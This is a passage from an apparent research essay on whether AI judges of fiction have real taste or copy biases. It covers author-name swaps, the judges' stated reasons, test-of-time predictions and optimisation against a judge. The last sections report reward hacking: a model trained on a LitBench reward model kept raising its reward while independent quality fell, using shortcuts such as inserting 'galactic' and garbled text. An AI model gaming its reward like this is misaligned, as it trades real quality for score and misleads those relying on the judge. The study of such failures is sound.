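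A mismatch with the second panel would not prove that the judge copied the first panel's prejudice, because the second panel could have a prejudice of its own, or the two panels could have legitimately different tastes. A match would not be conclusive either, because both panels may share the prejudices of their time.

### Irrelevant changes

A judge's verdict should change when testers plant a flaw in a work, but not when they make a harmless change. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of tests for AI judges in general, includes both kinds of change. It counts new formatting and paraphrases as harmless, so a reliable judge should score them the same as the original. This rule doesn't suit creative work, where a paraphrase can ruin a poem and new line breaks can change its rhythm. The safest way to test whether a verdict stays the same is to change something outside the work, such as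 the author's name.

Researchers could give a judge the same unknown story twice, first under an unknown name and then under Alice Munro's. *When AI reviews science* (2026) describes a similar experiment with two AI referees. Telling them that a paper came from a prestigious source raised its score by 0.25 points on average, and suggesting a low-prestige source lowered it by 0.72. In literature, the experiments that swapped author labels found large effects on AI judges.

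Famous names influence people's ratings too. *Results of a Single Blind Literary Taste Test* (2020) had readers rate short fragments of Dutch novels without seeing the author or title. It compared their ratings with those from an earlier survey of 401 novels identified by author and title. In the survey, *Tonio*, by A. F. Th. van der Heijden, came seventh and *Vloed*, by Smit, came 103rd. In the blind test, their fragments both scored 4.3. A fragment may not represent a whole novel, but an AI judge trained on the survey's ratings could have learned to value reputation as well as prose.

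Removing the author's name doesn't always make a judge blind. When Moëll had DeepSeek R1 assess 30 published texts, it identified the author or work in its written reasoning for six of them, all by well-known writers. The four literary passages it recognised averaged 9.5, while the only one it didn't recognise, by James Baldwin, scored 8. Five passages are too few to show that recognition raised the scores. Moëll also wrote imitations of five famous authors, which scored 1.5 points lower than the originals, but the imitations were probably worse. Unpublished stories by accomplished writers would make a better test.

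Passing the test shows only that the changes the researchers tried don't affect the AI's judgments. Those judgments could be completely unaffected by names and still favor long sentences, as the panel's do.

### Comparing reasons

An AI judge and human experts can reject the same story for different reasons. If the judge's stated reason is that the ending contradicts the plot, and the experts' is that the setting is unfashionable, their agreement is partly a coincidence.

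Chakrabarty and colleagues describe a case in which a language model preferred a machine's version of a passage to the original by the Nobel-winning writer Annie Ernaux. The model praised the machine's version for its clarity, emotional depth, imagery and flow. General readers in the 2025 study also tended to mention clarity and flow. If a judge regularly gave such reasons, researchers would have grounds to think it had learned general readers' taste.

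A model can learn to imitate reasons as well as verdicts. To train some versions of their reward model, Chakrabarty and colleagues had two professional writers provide five sample explanations, then had Claude write similar ones for the rest of the training data. A judge trained this way may sound like a critic even if the reasons it gives don't affect its scores. Researchers can check by changing a feature the judge mentions and seeing whether the score changes. DeepSeek R1 often praised precise word choice in Moëll's texts, yet plainer words made little difference to its scores.

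The reasons a judge gives should also be true of the work. In *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts*, a model rated 91% of one AI reviewer's comments as faithful to the story, 83% of the other's, and 73% of the merged comments. Merging seems to have introduced errors, though no human confirmed the model's ratings.

None of this compares an AI judge's reasons with experts' reasons on the same stories. The Torrance study could be used for such a comparison, because its experts gave a written reason with each verdict. No published study seems to have measured how often an AI judge and an expert fault the same passage for the same reason.

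If an AI judge and the experts give different reasons, that doesn't settle whether the AI is only imitating. Experts may be unable to say what moved them, which is one argument for Amabile's rule against asking them to explain. The AI may also notice a merit that no one on the panel mentioned. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes work by Zou and Xu, who train models on experts' written reasoning instead of a fixed list of criteria. They argue that a list can't include merits that nobody foresaw. Their method might pass on more of an expert's judgment, along with any prejudice in the expert's reasoning.

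### Predicting later verdicts

One test, based on Hume's test of time, is to compare a judge's scores with the opinions of later critics. A judge trained on the critics of 1757 would have passed if it had agreed with them that Milton was better than Ogilby but ranked Bunyan above Addison, as later critics did. If it had only copied the prejudices of 1757, it would have put Addison first.

To run the test today, researchers would have an AI judge score new stories, save the scores, and wait twenty years to see which stories critics still admire. To pass, the judge would have to predict those stories better than the original panel's scores did. Nobody seems to have done this, and language models have not existed long enough for a result.

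The nearest studies do not separate judgment from imitation. In *OracleProto* (2026), a forecasting test, models tried to predict the 2026 nominees for the Hugo Award for best series, a science fiction and fantasy prize. They searched the web for eligibility rules and announcements, so a good forecast would have shown research skill rather than literary taste. *Good Books are Complex Matters* (2024) found that measurable features of novels, such as how hard they are for a language model to predict word by word, partly predict whether they belong to the canon or have been listed for awards. Canonical novels are harder to predict. But the novels already had those reputations, and the paper leaves changes over time to future research.

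Correctly predicting later fame would not prove that a judge has taste. Early prizes can make a career, as they did for the pianists in the Brussels competition, so a judge that predicts prizes may also predict fame. A judge that has learned a prejudice may succeed too, because some prejudices last for centuries.

### Choosing the highest-scoring text

The tests so far can all use works written without regard to the judge. Optimisation instead searches for works that the judge will score highly, either by selecting the highest-scoring of several texts or by training a model to write them. It is the hardest test because it raises whichever of Q, B and F is easiest to raise. For example, a model can add the word "galactic" to a story much more easily than it can improve the plot.

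Chakrabarty and colleagues tested the reward model's selections with nine professional writers. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 first produced 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Versions of both models fine-tuned on professional edits then produced 20 edited candidates for each draft. The reward model scored every candidate, and the researchers discarded any that scored below the draft. Three writers ranked each set of texts, which contained the draft, a randomly chosen edit and the highest-scoring edit.

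The highest-scoring edits had an average rank of 1.58, where 1 is best, compared with 2.09 for the random edits and 2.26 for the drafts. The experts agreed with the reward model 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the gap between its scores was more than one point. An individual expert preferred the higher-scoring text 55% of the time when the gap was half a point or less, and 80% of the time when it was more than three points.

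The comparison between the two edits is the most informative, because the same model wrote both and the reward model chose only one. The chosen edit ranked half a place higher on average, while the random edit ranked less than a fifth of a place above the draft. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward model's choice. Machines wrote all three texts, so the reward model couldn't have been picking out human work, though it may have favoured the text that sounded least like a machine.

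The trial provides less evidence about whether the model and the nine writers share a prejudice. The nine writers came from the mailing lists of leading MFA programmes, and writers with similar training had made the edits that the reward model learned from. If those programmes teach a particular taste, the model could have learned it and the nine writers would have favoured it. The nine writers also never saw the discarded edits, some of which they might have liked.

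Choosing the highest-scoring of 20 texts is fairly mild optimisation. If scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of 20 is typically about 1.9 standard deviations above average. If scores also correlate with quality at 0.5, the chosen text will be about 0.9 standard deviations better than average. On these assumptions, choosing from more texts would keep improving quality, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Quality would fall only if the relationship between score and quality broke down among unusual texts, which training a model is likely to produce.

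### Training a writer against the judge

The story-writing model that Baldo and colleagues trained on a *LitBench* reward model went through far more optimisation than the drafts did. It wrote 512 stories at each of 200 steps, 16 for each prompt, or about 100,000 in total. Training pushed it towards those that scored above their prompt's average. Its reward kept rising after its score on a separate test had begun to fall.

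The model used to find overused habits to penalise identified 15, including circular, pseudo-profound dialogue, sentimental epilogues, sceptics who convert instantly, plots that grow to a cosmic scale, and garbled text. The garbled text is almost certainly a sign of a shortcut, since few readers would want it, but the sentimental epilogues could reflect a taste of the Reddit users whose votes trained the reward model.

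In the separate test that showed the decline, a language model, GLM 5.2, scored the stories on 22 criteria, rather than a panel of experts. GLM 5.2 had also proposed the penalties, so some of the improvement from them may reflect its own preferences. Two other AI judges confirmed the pattern in the counselling experiment, but the paper reports no such check for the stories.

Training against a judge can also appear to work very well. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) used an AI judge's verdicts to train a small model to write Chinese greetings, and reports that 92% to 97% of the model's greetings were excellent, depending on the measure. Greetings are short and conventional, so a model has less room to develop bad habits than when it writes stories.

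Higher scores from an AI judge don't by themselves show that the writing has improved. In Li, Song and colleagues' *LLM Review* (2026), three copies of a model criticised one another's science fiction stories and then revised their own. GPT-4o gave the revised stories an average score of 4.0 out of 5, compared with about 3.5 for a single model's stories. Nine students also rated the revised stories, but not the single model's, so their ratings can't show whether people would have noticed an improvement.

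For the same reason, the next step with the *LitBench* reward model would be to show people its highest-scoring stories. No published study seems to have done this. If Reddit users from the same forum liked the "galactic" stories but outside critics did not, the reward model probably copied the users' taste. If both groups disliked the stories, the model must have relied on a shortcut.
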